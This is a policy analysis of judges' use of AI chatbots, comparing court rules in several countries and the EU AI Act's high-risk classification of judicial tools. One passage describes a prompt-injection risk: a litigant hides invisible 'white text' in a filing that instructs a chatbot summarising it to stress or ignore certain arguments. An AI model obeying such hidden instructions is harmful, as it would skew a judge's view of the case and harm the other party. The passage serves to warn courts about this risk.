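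A more accurate chatbot helps an official who uses it exactly as before, but people adjust how they use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 summaries, and a wary judge catches 8 of the errors and misses 2. A better model makes only 4 errors per 100, but after months of good summaries the judge has relaxed and catches 2, so 2 still get through. If the judge also asks for 300 summaries instead of 100, 6 errors get through, even though the chatbot is less than half as likely to be wrong.

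Nobody has shown that judges behave like this, and the real numbers could well be better. If the error rate fell to 1 in 100, even a judge who checked nothing would be better off than before. But a court can't work out how many errors will reach its rulings from a model's accuracy alone. It also needs to know how often its own people catch them, which it could measure by planting known errors in practice drafts. Worledge and colleagues did something close to this when they measured the students against cases whose defects the researchers already knew.

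Better models also change the kind of problem a judge has to catch. In the South Dakota version of the car accident, GPT-5 chose the law of the state where both people had lived in all 100 runs, while the 48 human judges split 22 to 26. If the standard allows both answers, a judge who asks GPT-5 for a draft will get a fluent, well-sourced argument for one of them every time. A judge who has read both briefs will know there was another side, but one who has read only the draft could confirm that every citation is genuine and still not find out.

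## What do courts' own rules allow and forbid?

Courts began writing rules on generative AI about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Most allow judges to use it for summaries, editing and office work, but require them to check its output and decide cases personally. The rules differ much more on whether a judge may use a consumer chatbot, what a judge may type into it, whether the parties have a right to know, and what happens to a judge who breaks the rules.

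### Nine sets of rules

England and Wales has two current documents on judicial use of AI. The guidance for judges, last updated in October 2025, gives practical advice. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published on 9 October 2026, covers how the judiciary adopts and supervises AI tools.

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. A spokesperson declined to give FedScoop a copy (*Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*). The public knows its contents mainly from a summary in a letter from the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The judiciary does not seem to have replaced the guidance since.

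Chubut's high court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia, adopted its directive, *Acuerdo Plenario N° 5435/2025* (2025), two months before the Esquel conviction. Colombia's judicial council, the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, issued *Agreement No. PCSJA24-12243* (2024) after the Constitutional Court's ruling in the Cartagena case. Brazil's National Justice Council (CNJ) issued *Resolução nº 615* in March 2025.

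The strictest rules in this group are in a policy that the High Court of the Indian state of Kerala published for the state's district courts in July 2025. Italy has the only statute, Law 132 of September 2025, and its judicial council added recommendations a month later. CEPEJ and UNESCO published non-binding guidelines for courts in 2025.

| Rules | Which tools | Which tasks | What data | Disclosure | After a breach |
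|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Approved tools only | Summaries and office work; no weighing evidence or deciding | Only public information in a public chatbot | No general duty | Judge accountable; no penalty stated |
| US federal courts | Each court decides | Caution against delegating decisions | General advice on confidentiality | Judge should consider it | No penalty described |
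| Chubut | Secure platforms, none named | Summaries and drafts; no decisions | Anonymised | No duty | No penalty stated; ruling stands unless it caused harm |
| Colombia | Specialised, supervised tools favoured | Text correction and synthesis; no replacing the judge's reasoning | No exposure of personal data | Yes, in detail | Ruling invalid if AI replaced the judge |
| Brazil | Court's own tool preferred; personal subscription if there is none | Drafting on the judge's instructions; no independent decisions | No sealed material in private tools unless anonymised | Judge's choice, plus an internal log | CNJ can investigate the judge |
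| Kerala | Approved tools only | Non-judicial work only | No cloud services unless approved | Internal log | Penalties |
| Italy | Tools the justice ministry authorises | Support work; law, facts, evidence and rulings reserved to the judge | No confidential data in unauthorised tools | No duty in the statute | No specific penalty in the statute |
| CEPEJ | Official tools under contract | Support for the judge | Contract bars retraining on court data | Yes, for drafting decisions | Not binding |
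| UNESCO | Tools the court has assessed | Support for the judge | Protection of personal and confidential data | Encouraged | Not binding |

### Tools and data

The English guidance of 2025 advises judges who use a public chatbot to turn off the chat history, use a work device, refuse the permissions a phone app requests, and enter only information that is already public. The 2026 statement is stricter. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have web access switched off.

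The two documents are not fully consistent, though the judiciary presents them as complementary. A judge who reads only the guidance could conclude that asking ChatGPT a quick question is fine if the question contains no case details. The statement was written to guide senior judges and the officials who run the courts, so it is an odd place to put a ban that applies to every judge.

Switching off web access protects confidentiality, since a search query built from a case file can reveal the file's contents. But the chatbot then answers legal questions from its training data, which makes it even less reliable for legal research. The setting therefore suits summarising uploaded documents. The guidance advises against using AI to find law that the judge could not verify independently.

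In Brazil, according to the local news site Itabira Online, judges should preferably use a tool that their court provides and monitors, but they may subscribe to a commercial chatbot themselves if the court offers none. This is realistic, because a judge with a heavy caseload and no official tool will probably use a chatbot anyway, and a permitted subscription at least comes with conditions. For example, judges may not put sealed material into private models unless it has been anonymised. The weakness is that the court has given general approval to a product that nobody there has assessed.

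Chubut's directive expressly covers "personal use" of generative AI for official work. It calls for anonymised data and secure platforms but does not name any platforms. Judge Richeri's use of a chatbot in the Esquel case may therefore have been permitted in principle, even if he broke the rule on personal data.

In the United States, the rules depend on the court. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) cites a federal judge, Xavier Rodriguez, as saying that each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy. In March 2026 the Judicial Conference of the United States (2026), which sets policy for the federal courts, recorded that a committee was still considering whether to enable the generative AI features in the research products the judiciary already buys. Yet many judges in the Northwestern survey had already used such a feature in Westlaw, perhaps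 through pilots or local arrangements.

State courts' rules can be firmer. New York's interim policy limits generative AI to approved products, according to The Law Reporters' *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *NY Court System Issues Rules for AI Use by Judges, Staff* (2025) reports that the policy covers court work on any device, so it applies even when a judge uses a personal phone.

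### Why summaries are allowed and decisions are not

Most of these rules allow summaries and editing because the judge has an original to check them against, which a suggested outcome lacks.

Another reason for limiting chatbot use is that the law gives the power to decide to a particular person, and the parties are entitled to that person's judgment even if a machine would decide better. Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on this idea. Italy's statute is the most explicit, reserving to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The European Commission draws a similar line when it classifies court software under the AI Act.

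Another common justification, that chatbots reason badly about law, has become less convincing. The English guidance of October 2025 advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". This is inconsistent with the results of Posner and Saran's experiment with GPT-5. A ban based on poor performance will become harder to defend every year, so courts that want to keep the ban should defend it on the ground that the authority to decide belongs to judges. The 2026 statement does this. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine outcomes or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, and that judges must remain responsible for decisions.

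Summarising evidence is hard to separate from weighing it. If a chatbot summarises a deposit dispute and leaves out the tenant's email about damp, a judge who relies only on the summary won't know the email exists. The omission has the same effect as deciding that the email didn't matter, even though nobody asked the chatbot to weigh the evidence.

The parties could try to influence what a chatbot includes in its summary. The English guidance warns judges about "white text", which is the same colour as the page, so a computer can read it but a person can't. A litigant could use it in a filing to hide an instruction telling a chatbot to stress one argument or ignore another. A judge who read the page would see nothing unusual, and one who read only the summary would be even less likely to notice.

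England's rule is that "Judges must always read the underlying documents." This is the best safeguard in any of the nine sets of rules, but it eliminates most of the time a summary could save. A summary can still help a judge write the background section of a ruling weeks after reading the file and hearing the case. By then, the judge can notice an omission much more easily than at the start.

Brazil's resolution instead classifies software by who decides the substance of a case. Software that drafts supporting text is low risk if the judge supervises it and gives the instructions, particularly on the merits. Software that assesses evidence, or reaches conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts, is high risk. This test is better than one based on the type of document, because the same draft judgment can be a write-up of the judge's decision or a substitute for it. As the Cartagena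 ruling showed, a reader can't tell which from the draft.

The July 2025 policy of the Washington, D.C. courts forbids users to delegate decisions to any AI tool. But *Guardrails First* (Murph, 2026) reports that a guide for the same courts' support staff permits using AI to predict case outcomes and assess the risk of reoffending. A judge who sees a high risk score before sentencing still makes the decision, but the score probably influences it. The task force behind the policy is co-chaired by John Howard, the judge who wrote separately about AI in the case of the dog in the hot car.

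Kerala bans its district judges from using AI in judicial work. They may not use it to reach findings, reliefs, orders or judgments "under any circumstances", according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. BOOM's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide* reports that the ban extends to drafting orders, and that judges may use approved tools only for non-judicial work. The policy covers AI-powered legal research databases as well as chatbots, according to India TV's *Kerala High Court bans AI use in judicial decisions* (2025). The 2024 guidelines of the Supreme Court of New South Wales, in Australia, go further on one point by telling judges not to use generative AI even to proofread a draft judgment.

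Strict rules like these are easy to apply, because a judge doesn't have to decide whether a request counts as summarising or weighing. But they also forbid a lot of harmless help with grammar, and a judge who thinks a rule is silly is more likely to break it quietly.

*Bench and Bot* (Jhalnia, 2025) criticises a further gap in Kerala's policy, which binds district courts but not appellate courts. A policy like this would cover a trial court like the one in Andhra Pradesh that cited four fake decisions, but not a high court judge like Justice Chitkara, who asked ChatGPT about bail.

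California's Judicial Council lets each court write its own policy on generative AI or forbid it, and the council's rules allow judges to use AI "for adjudicative tasks", according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *Law360 has California Courts Set AI Rules Allowing Flexibility For Judges* (2025). The council left questions of judicial ethics to the state's Supreme Court.

### Rules for the judge, not for the chatbot

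Courts can discipline their own judges and staff, but they don't regulate software companies, so none of these rules changes what a chatbot does. A district judge in Kerala can ask ChatGPT who should win a case and get an answer as easily as a judge in California, because Kerala's ban applies to the judge and OpenAI has no duty to enforce it.

Courts can influence a product when they buy it. The English judiciary can insist on UK data storage and no web access because its suppliers want its business. That influence covers only the approved account, so a judge who opens the ordinary version of the same chatbot at home gets the ordinary settings. Brazil's resolution also sets conditions for the companies, including a ban on training their models on court data. But a judge with a personal subscription has to read the terms and find the relevant setting.

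In effect, the courts are writing the statement of purpose that the provider of a general-purpose product leaves out. A policy that allows Copilot for summaries and forbids it for deciding outcomes works much like the leaflet in a thermometer's box. Under the English statement, a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess the legal, ethical and security issues before a new product or a new use can go ahead, so approving Copilot for summaries doesn't automatically approve it for anything else.

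Most of these rules assign chatbots a purpose without requiring the proof of accuracy that the maker of a fever thermometer has to provide. They rely on the judge's checking instead. England is a partial exception, because the judiciary ran pilots on summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. Rose reports that the pilots examined how reliable the tools were and how much checking they needed. Error rates from those pilots would be more useful than another general warning to a judge deciding how carefully to read a Copilot chronology.

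### Whether to tell the parties

Colombia's Constitutional Court gave judges a long list of things to disclose to the parties about their use of AI, and CEPEJ also requires transparency about drafting. England and Wales imposes no general duty to disclose, and neither does Chubut's directive, though it mentions transparency as a principle. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts describes a recommendation that users consider whether to disclose, and to whom. Brazil lets judges choose whether to mention AI in the ruling but has the court's system record its use automatically, for statistics and possible audits.

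The main argument for disclosure is that parties can't challenge something they don't know about. Disclosure may also make judges more careful, since few would want to sign a statement that they had checked a summary when they hadn't.

Opponents of a duty to disclose AI use cite the secrecy of deliberation, on which Chubut's high court relied. They also fear pointless appeals. A losing party with no other grounds could appeal because the judgment mentions AI, and the winner would have to pay for more litigation even if the judge had only used AI to check spelling. Only judges who disclosed their AI use would face these appeals, which would discourage others from disclosing theirs.

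A judge can disclose chatbot use in a short statement without revealing the deliberation, which weakens the argument from secrecy. For example, "I used Copilot to summarise the parties' documents and checked the summaries" reveals nothing about what the judge thought of the case. But a prompt such as "give me reasons to doubt the second witness" reveals a great deal, and there is a good case for not disclosing it to the parties.

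The worry that disclosure will prompt appeals is more serious, but it depends on what appeal courts do with the information. Chubut's high court held that a breach of its AI directive doesn't by itself void a ruling. If other courts followed this, a losing party would gain nothing from a disclosure unless it helped them find an actual error or some other harm, and most lawyers would advise against appealing. A rule against automatic annulment therefore makes disclosure much less likely to prompt appeals. Chubut has adopted that rule without requiring disclosure, the combination that leaves litigants with the least information and the heaviest burden of proof.

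England may soon treat witnesses differently from judges. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has recommended that witnesses and experts declare their use of AI, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Lawyers need not mention AI if they use it responsibly, though the judges' guidance makes this depend on the context. Singling out witnesses makes sense because a statement is evidence of what a person remembers, and a chatbot's wording could change it. But a judge who relies on a chatbot's summary of that statement is also relying on the chatbot's wording instead of the witness's.

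How much a judge must disclose also matters. Christopher McNall, the British tax judge, disclosed the tool, the task and his checks, so a taxpayer whose argument was left out would know where to look. A bare statement that AI "assisted" with a ruling would soon become boilerplate. Colombia's list requires too much. Judges who had to explain their qualifications and justify the need for the tool every time they used it to correct a paragraph would probably stop using it or stop mentioning it.

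The most sensible threshold is whether the tool selected or supplied any of the content. Spelling corrections would not meet it, but summaries of evidence, legal research and draft reasons would. Judges would still have to give the parties any material that is new to the case, such as the Dutch judge's figures on solar panels, before ruling.

California's model policy for court staff requires a label or watermark on work for the public if a substantial part of it is AI-generated, according to California Courts' *AI Task Force Workstreams* (2025). Judges' own decision-making falls under a separate standard, so a court leaflet on parking fines could need a label when a judgment doesn't.

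### Breaches, and whether anyone would notice

Kerala's is the only court AI policy in the table that itself provides for penalties. Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025) reports the penalties without specifying them. Elsewhere, a judge who breaks the rules faces the ordinary disciplinary system, if anyone complains. Under the English guidance, a judge who accidentally puts confidential information into a chatbot should tell their leadership judge and the Judicial Office, and report any personal data as a data incident.

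Judicial independence probably explains much of this restraint. A court administration that punished judges for how they prepared their rulings could also use that power against judges whose rulings it disliked. Ramos (2026), in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, asks how far the resolutions of Brazil's CNJ can bind judges, given that the law guarantees their independence.

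Evidence on whether judges know the rules is limited. In a UNESCO survey of judges and other legal professionals in 96 countries, published in 2024, 44 percent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 percent said their institution had issued guidelines or offered training. Most of the rules in the table are newer than that survey. The Northwestern survey went out nearly five months after every federal judge was supposed to have received the interim guidance, and about a quarter of the judges still said their chambers had no official AI policy. They may not have ignored the guidance, since it doesn't require each chambers to have a policy, but it seems to have made little impression on them.

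A consultant at the National Center for State Courts, which advises courts, told Law360 in June 2026 that the centre knew of no state court system that had specifically mandated AI training for judges. But New York's policy, which covers all the state's judges, reportedly mandated such training in October 2025. The centre may not have known about the requirement, it may define training for judges more narrowly, or the requirement may exist mainly on paper.

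Colombia has the best baseline for measuring the effect of court rules on AI. Gutiérrez and Peralta ran three surveys of Colombian judicial staff on AI between February and July 2024, before the judicial council issued its rules that December. The first had 1,391 respondents, all of whom had enrolled in a course on AI in the courts, so they were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. Asking a similar group similar questions again would show whether the rules changed anything.

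There is even less evidence on whether judges follow the rules. The faulty federal orders in New Jersey and Mississippi came out before the interim guidance, so they didn't breach it, although the New Jersey intern broke the judge's own ban. In Esquel, section IV of the conviction named three people two months after Chubut's directive asked for anonymised data. These are only a few cases, and all of them are known because of a mistake.

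A court can't learn much more without some way of checking. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that New York's courts gave no immediate answer when asked how they would monitor compliance. Their policy covers personal phones, but they can't see what a judge types into one. Courts in Kerala must keep audit logs of every use, recording the tool and how someone verified the result, according to Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025). Those logs will be useful for approved tools, but a judge who uses a banned one is unlikely to record it.

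Río Negro's experience suggests that people will report their AI use when they have little to fear. The province's administrative courts declared AI assistance in most of their recent rulings, and neighbouring Chubut modelled its directive partly on Río Negro's protocol. The declarations don't show how well anyone checked the output, but they give the courts a list of rulings to sample. Kerala's courts, which have a ban and penalties, should expect far fewer entries in their logs, and they won't be able to tell whether judges are obeying the rules or not reporting their use.

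## Does the EU AI Act cover a judge who uses a consumer chatbot?

Courts' own rules tell judges how to use a chatbot, while the EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, including software intended to help judges with facts and law. Those duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them in July 2026 to December 2027. After that, whether they cover a judge's consumer chatbot will depend mainly on how its provider describes and advertises it.

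### The provider sets the purpose

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, which has eight areas, including the administration of justice. The most detailed guide to both is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. According to the draft, the Annex III list is exhaustive, so a use that merely resembles a listed one does not count.

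The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a blog post from a compliance company, reports that the Commission took comments until 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December.

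Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use that the provider states in its materials, so the provider determines the classification before the product goes on sale. According to the European Commission, a system can't be high-risk under Article 6(2) unless its intended purpose includes a use listed in Annex III. A system with such a purpose is high-risk even if nobody has ever used it.

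The provider of a high-risk system must account for reasonably foreseeable misuse, defined in Article 3(13), when managing the system's risks. The provider of a chatbot that isn't high-risk has no such duty under these rules, even if it is predictable that judges will ask the chatbot about their cases.

### What counts as helping a judge

Point 8(a) of Annex III covers systems meant to be used by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to particular facts. The Act joins these two kinds of help with "and", but the European Commission treats either as enough. A company whose tool only researches the law could dispute this, since a literal reading seems to require both. The Commission's reading fits the rule's aim better, because a tool that misinterprets a statute can change a ruling even if the judge then applies the statute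 unaided.

A judicial authority is a court or similar body that decides cases. The term doesn't include the officials who run the court service, or regulators such as competition authorities. A court-appointed expert who writes a report may act on the court's behalf, but the parties' lawyers do not. The same tool can therefore be high-risk if it is intended for the court's expert but not if it is intended for a party's lawyer.

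The Commission also distinguishes retrieving information from interpreting it. Software that finds documents or searches for keywords is normally not covered by point 8(a), while software that draws legal conclusions or resolves an ambiguity is likely to be covered. By that test, a tool intended to answer questions like Judge Newsom's about "physically restrained" would probably be high-risk.

A tool meant for the Dutch judge's questions about solar panels might not be high-risk. The average life of a panel is general information, and the Commission treats a tool that supplies general information as preparatory if it doesn't evaluate the case at hand. Yet the Dutch judge's figures helped set the damages, whereas Newsom's thirty answers changed nothing. Annex III classifies tools by the kind of help they give, which is a poor guide to how much an answer affected a case.

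### Four exemptions, and why human review isn't one

Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt a system that falls within Annex III if the system is meant for one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
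- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files

The provider decides for itself whether one of the four exceptions applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wants these exceptions read narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights.

A system that profiles people can't be exempt. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Software that read a tenant's messages and rated her honesty would almost certainly be profiling her.

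A provider also can't avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to check the output. The Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for. It matters only as evidence of what the system does, for example that it merely polishes a text the judge has finished. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a drafting tool is still high-risk even if a judge reviews every word. Most of the courts' own rules, by contrast, rely on the judge's checking to make chatbot use acceptable.

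### Four requests to one chatbot

Suppose a judge in an EU country makes four requests to the same chatbot while deciding a dispute over a rental deposit. Each request resembles one of the Commission's examples, which also appear in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* on the Commission's help site.

| The judge's request | Closest example from the Commission | Status of a tool made only for this |
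|---|---|---|
| "Correct the grammar in this paragraph" | Proofreading a judgment without changing its content | Not high-risk, since it improves finished work |
| "Find cases on rental deposits" | Searching a case-law database by area of law or keyword | Not high-risk, since it works as a search engine |
| "Here are the facts. Which precedents apply, and how?" | Selecting precedents by analysing the facts of a case | High-risk, with no exemption |
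| "Write the reasons for my ruling" | Drafting a judgment or part of one, especially the reasoning | High-risk |

The European Commission says the proofreading exemption does not cover edits that change anyone's rights or legal position. A tool that changed "may" to "must" in an order would go beyond improving the text, even if the user asked only for better grammar.

The keyword example assumes a database of real decisions, but a chatbot may invent a case. This doesn't affect the classification, which depends on the task and not on how often the tool gets it wrong.

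Whether a chatbot searches for precedents or selects them depends on who analyses the case. A judge who types "rental deposits, damp" has already decided what the dispute is about, while one who pastes in the facts leaves that to the chatbot, which may treat the case as one about late payment and return different precedents. The Commission's distinction is sound here, but a user can turn a search into a selection by adding one paragraph to a message.

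The Commission separately considers a tool that drafts small-claims decisions from structured data and templates. It rules out any exemption because the tool works so close to the decision. A deposit dispute would often be a small claim.

Summaries, which most courts' own rules allow, are harder to classify. The Commission treats a case-law database that summarises published decisions as performing a narrow procedural task, but it says a tool that identifies the relevant legal aspects of its sources and summarises them is likely to be high-risk. Any useful summary of a case file has to select what is relevant. The Commission could help judges a good deal by specifying in the final guidelines which summaries are high-risk.

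In one of the Commission's examples, a judge drafts a decision and then uses a tool that compares the draft with the file and lists factual points the draft seems to have missed. The Commission would exempt this tool as long as it doesn't suggest how to resolve those points. A tool that proposed a different outcome at the same stage would not be exempt. The exemption fits the evidence on anchoring, since the judge forms a view before seeing the tool's output.

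The classifications above are for four separate tools, but the judge used one chatbot. The Commission assesses a system in its combined configuration, so a provider can't exempt a chatbot by pointing to its harmless functions. If drafting rulings is part of a chatbot's intended purpose, the whole chatbot is high-risk, even for a judge who only uses it to correct grammar. Otherwise, it isn't high-risk, even when a judge uses it to write a judgment. A software company can use the table to classify a product, but a judge can't use it to determine whether a given request to ChatGPT is subject to the high-risk rules.

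### Broad marketing and small print

Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines covers systems that providers present as useful for almost anything. If a provider does not "consistently limit its application or exclude high-risk uses", the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote them. Any limits must be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials.

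This would be a serious problem for the large chatbot companies if their policies stayed as they were at the end of 2025. OpenAI's usage policy then prohibited automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including law, migration, law enforcement and essential government services. Google's policy prohibited automated decisions that harm people's rights in areas such as law and social welfare if no human supervised them. Anthropic's policy required a qualified professional to review legal guidance and decisions before anyone finalised them.

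A judge who reads a chatbot's draft before signing it would have complied with all three policies. They prohibited decisions made without a human, while point 8(a) covers any tool meant to assist a human who decides. A clause requiring human review therefore doesn't exclude the high-risk use, and arguably confirms that the provider expects it. Some providers had gone further by 2025 and excluded high-risk uses altogether, as Bertuzzi reported, and the companies can revise their policies at any time.

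The companies were also selling to governments. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the US federal government, including the judiciary, for one dollar. Google and OpenAI made similarly cheap offers to federal agencies, and in September OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector. These were institutional products, so they don't prove what the consumer versions were for, and the American offers are weak evidence of a purpose in Europe. But a company that tells governments its model is good at their work will find it harder to show that it consistently rules out that work for a consumer version with the same model and nearly the same name.

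Limits built into the chatbot may count for more than limits in a policy. Influencing elections is another Annex III use, and the European Commission writes that a general-purpose system with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that clearly replies that it can't give voting advice, would not fall under that category. A provider could make the same argument for a chatbot that declined to decide live court cases. Questions about how to vote are easy to recognise, but a chatbot can't easily tell whether someone describing a deposit dispute is a judge, a law student or the tenant, so a refusal broad enough to stop the judge would also stop the other two.

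Paragraph 12 is open to challenge because the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider intends, not by what users could foreseeably do. The amending law strengthens that objection. It bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and it separately bans systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. Because lawmakers listed foreseeable results as a separate ground in that ban, a chatbot company could argue that intended purpose does not include foreseeable use elsewhere in the Act.

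The Commission could reply that it relies mainly on how broadly the provider itself presents the chatbot, and that foreseeability only supports the inference. I expect this reply to succeed against a company that advertises its chatbot for legal work, but it is much weaker against one that only calls its product a helpful assistant.

### Who answers for a ruling the chatbot drafted

Suppose that in 2028 a judge uses a personal chatbot account to draft the reasons for a ruling. There are three possible outcomes, depending on the provider's materials and on how the courts read Article 25.

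#### The company is the provider of a high-risk system

If paragraph 12 applies to the chatbot, the company would have to manage the system's risks, keep technical documentation, design the system for human oversight, test its accuracy and carry out a conformity assessment, which it may do itself for court software. Its broad marketing would probably also leave open other Annex III uses, such as screening job applicants, so it would have to do the same for those. Most companies would presumably change their marketing to avoid these obligations.

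Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Public bodies must also register their use and, under Article 27, assess its effect on fundamental rights before they start. A court couldn't do any of this for an account it didn't know about.

Article 26 also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk Annex III system helps make decisions about them. A judge would therefore have to disclose using such a system, which Italy's statute and many of the other court rules do not require. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects the person. Both would help the tenant, though she could use her right to an explanation only if the judge had told her about the system.

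It isn't obvious who the deployer would be. A court that supplies Copilot to its judges clearly uses it under its own authority, as the Act's definition requires. When a judge secretly uses a personal account, the court has exercised no authority over the tool, and the judge may personally be the deployer. One person would then have to do paperwork meant for an institution, and the court would not be responsible because it failed to notice the judge's chatbot use.

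#### The court or the judge becomes the provider

Article 25(1)(c) applies when someone other than the provider changes the purpose of an AI system, expressly including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk. A deployer that does this becomes the provider of the high-risk system, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, which reproduces the text, shows that the new provider takes on all the duties in Article 16. A judge in this position would have to produce technical documentation for a model that OpenAI or Google built, without access to its internal workings.

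Under Article 25(2), as revised by the amending law, the original provider must give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, explain known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted technical access for testing. But the original provider does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception would probably apply in most cases like the judge's, because a general chatbot avoids high-risk status under paragraph 12 mainly when its provider has clearly excluded high-risk uses, and the same exclusion releases the provider from helping. The court would then have a provider's duties without a practical way to meet them.

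A harder question is whether typing a request "modifies" a system's purpose. One argument that it does is that Article 25 is meant to make someone responsible whenever a system is put to a high-risk use. If use alone didn't count, a court could avoid every duty by choosing a tool whose provider forbids using it for court work.

The argument that a judge's request does not change a chatbot's intended purpose seems stronger to me. The Act determines a system's purpose from the provider's instructions, marketing and technical documents, and the request changes none of them. The Act also treats use outside that purpose separately, as misuse. If every such use changed the purpose, anyone who used a system for an Annex III task it wasn't intended for would immediately become a provider, and the most important kind of misuse would no longer count as misuse.

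On this view, a court changes the purpose only when it acts like a provider, such as by configuring a chatbot as a drafting assistant or instructing judges to draft with it. A court that openly approved a general chatbot for drafting the reasons for judgments, and wrote rules for that use, would therefore be more likely to become a provider than a court whose judges did the same in secret. Cautious court administrators may respond by approving fewer uses, which would leave more of the practice informal.

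The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which should settle some of this. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, said in June that the AI Office, the Commission body that helps enforce the Act, was still developing the guidelines. No draft was public by early December. Their most useful addition would be an example of a single professional using a consumer chatbot for one high-risk task.

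#### Nobody is the provider of a high-risk system

If the company has consistently excluded high-risk uses, and if a user's request doesn't change a system's purpose, the chatbot remains an ordinary product that a judge has misused. I think this is the most likely result for an individual judge with a personal account, provided that the company's marketing doesn't contradict the exclusion. Nobody would owe the tenant any of the high-risk protections, even though the chatbot wrote the reasons for the ruling against her.

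A few lighter duties would remain. The company would still have to meet the duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as documenting the model, but these aren't designed around any particular use. Deployers must support AI literacy among their staff. The amending law softened this duty, and the European Parliament and Council now state that it doesn't require any specific level of literacy. Article 50 requires a label on some AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. A judge who signs a ruling would normally meet that condition, if the label rule covers judgments at all.

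#### Which authority would decide

The amending law gives the AI Office exclusive power to supervise systems whose provider also built the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Systems covered by the justice entry in Annex III are an exception and stay with national authorities. A chatbot's intended purpose therefore determines both which duties apply and who enforces them, and the AI Office and a national authority could disagree about whether a chatbot is meant to assist judges. The court, as a deployer, would remain under national supervision. The Act also forbids market surveillance that interferes with judges acting in their judicial capacity, which would make it hard for any authority to examine how a judge reached a particular ruling.

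### Benefits, policing and migration

Agencies have their own entries in Annex III, and these are narrower than the one for courts. Point 5(a) covers systems meant to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or to grant or deny them. Point 6 covers five uses in law enforcement:

- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
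- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend
- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

Point 7 covers AI systems used in migration work as polygraphs, to assess the risks posed by people who want to enter or stay, to help examine asylum, visa and residence applications, or to identify people.

A chatbot meant to tell a caseworker whether a family qualifies for housing benefit would be high-risk, and so would one meant to assess an asylum claim. The known agency cases all happened outside the EU, and most would not fit the Act's high-risk categories anyway. None of the five policing entries covers a tool for writing an account of an officer's use of force, or one for checking when a football club last played in Britain. American humanities grants hardly count as essential public assistance. The child protection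 report from Victoria, Australia, comes closest because it concerned a vulnerable child and a public service, but it assessed the danger from the parents, not anyone's eligibility.

The agency entries mostly cover software that evaluates a person, but the errors in these cases were in paperwork that decision-makers later relied on. Point 8(a) is broader because it covers research into facts, which no agency entry does. A judge whose own software is high-risk could therefore rely on a police report containing a sentence made up by a tool that is not.

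The Act does regulate some uses directly, whatever the provider intended. Since February 2025, nobody may use an AI system to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. A police officer who asked a consumer chatbot to do that would break the law even if the chatbot's terms of service prohibited the request. Most informal official use falls well outside this ban, but the ban shows that EU lawmakers can write rules for users.

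### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, the duties for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council adopted an amending law on 8 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. The new Article 113 sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws. The EU delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

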